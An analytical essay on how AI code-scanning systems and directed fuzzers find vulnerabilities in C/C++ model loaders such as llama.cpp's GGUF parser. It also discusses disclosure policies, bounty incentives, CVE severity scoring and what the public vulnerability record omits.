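In 2026, AI systems became another important way to find bugs in C and C++ code. The post *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* describes a system from the startup AISLE that scans code, analyses possible bugs, and writes and checks patches. People choose the software and supervise the system but do not look for the bugs themselves. The system found all 12 new OpenSSL vulnerabilities announced in January 2026. In a comment on the post, a reader cites Anthropic's report that its Opus 4.6 model had found and validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source projects.

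These results cover encryption code and open-source software in general, so they do not show how many bugs AI systems would find in model loaders. But bugs in OpenSSL are hard to find because many people have already examined it. Bugs should be easier to find in a parser with little bounds checking, such as the GGUF parser in early 2024.

The tester must give a directed fuzzer target lines, a working harness and a special build. With AISLE, an AI system, the user chooses a project and the system selects code that looks suspicious. This would be useful for a new loader, where nobody knows which lines are wrong. It also avoids the analysis that took the directed fuzzer Beacon more than a day on OpenSSL.

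An AI system can also reason about the values a program computes, which is where directed fuzzing is weakest. Given the first GGUF advisory, a capable model could list the other additions and multiplications in the function and work out which ones might overflow. This task suits a system that can read code much better than it suits a fuzzer guided by distance to the target code, though no public test has compared the two approaches on this bug.

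A fuzzer has an advantage over an AI model reviewing code because it produces the file that caused each crash. The model can misread the code or overlook an earlier check, so its findings still need confirmation. AISLE's system sometimes builds a working attack for this purpose. llama.cpp's policy requires every report to include a working demonstration. The maintainers also reject reports written entirely by AI but allow AI assistance.

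An AI system could therefore pick a suspicious line and suggest the values that matter, and a fuzzer could then look for a complete file that triggers the bug. CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) describes a system under development in which a language model supervises the fuzzing process, from analysing code and writing tests to classifying the results. The system is meant to remove the many hours of preparation fuzzing usually requires. Less preparation would help undirected fuzzing at least as much as directed fuzzing.

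Faster discovery also creates more work for maintainers, and finding more suspicious lines is of limited use if nobody has time to check and fix them. In an email thread on disclosure in the age of language models, Tarreau (2026) quotes Jeremy Stanley on the increased volume of reports and the risk that details will become public too early.

### What the record leaves out

Rewards influence which bugs people look for and report. Pwn2Own paid $180,000 in the AI category, all for working attacks. A researcher can win a prize there for one logic error like Triton's, but not for twenty harmless crashes found by fuzzing. Contest results can also make a program look safer than it is. Nobody entered an attack on Ollama in Berlin, although FuzzingLabs had nearly finished one.

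Ventuzelo and Benazzouz found seven vulnerabilities in Ollama between October 2024 and February 2025 and reported them through Huntr, a bounty platform for AI software. Several reports went unreviewed for months. In one case, which did not involve memory safety, another company's AI code scanner later produced the same demonstration, and that company's report received the CVE. An AI tool can therefore get credit in the public record for a bug that people had reported earlier.

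Project rules also affect the count. In January 2026, the llama.cpp maintainers narrowed their definition of a vulnerability (ngxson, 2026, *security*). The packaged policy excludes experimental server features and server bugs that only cause a denial of service. Corona (2026) reports that by July 2026, the project's security instructions asked for reports to be filed as public issues. A change in the number of private advisories could therefore reflect these rules rather than code quality.

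Tokarev and Itach could not complete the disclosure process with llama.cpp's maintainers and got their CVE identifiers through another company, VulnCheck. A count of only llama.cpp's own advisories could therefore miss their findings. Fixes like Ollama's may never receive an identifier.

Severity scores are also hard to compare. CVE-2025-53630 has a score of 8.9 in OSV and 9.3 in Positive Technologies' entry, while the similar CVE-2026-27940 has 7.8. Much of the gap arises because the two bugs were scored under different versions of the scoring system, and because the first is classified as a network attack and the second as a local one, although both require the victim's program to load a malicious file.

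Several databases can repeat a single account of a vulnerability, so the number of entries doesn't show how much evidence there is. For example, *CVE-2026-27940 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), uses the same description as MITRE's record. If the original report doesn't say how the vulnerability was found, the copies usually don't either.

The largest gap in the public record is that it omits unsuccessful searches. Suppose 20 teams each fuzz a loader for a week and one finds a bug, while two people each read the code for a day and one finds a bug. The record would show one success for each method, despite 140 days of fuzzing and two days of reading. Without the hours and the failures, it is impossible to tell from the record which method is more efficient, or whether directed fuzzing is missing because people tried it on model loaders and found nothing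 or because hardly anyone has tried it.
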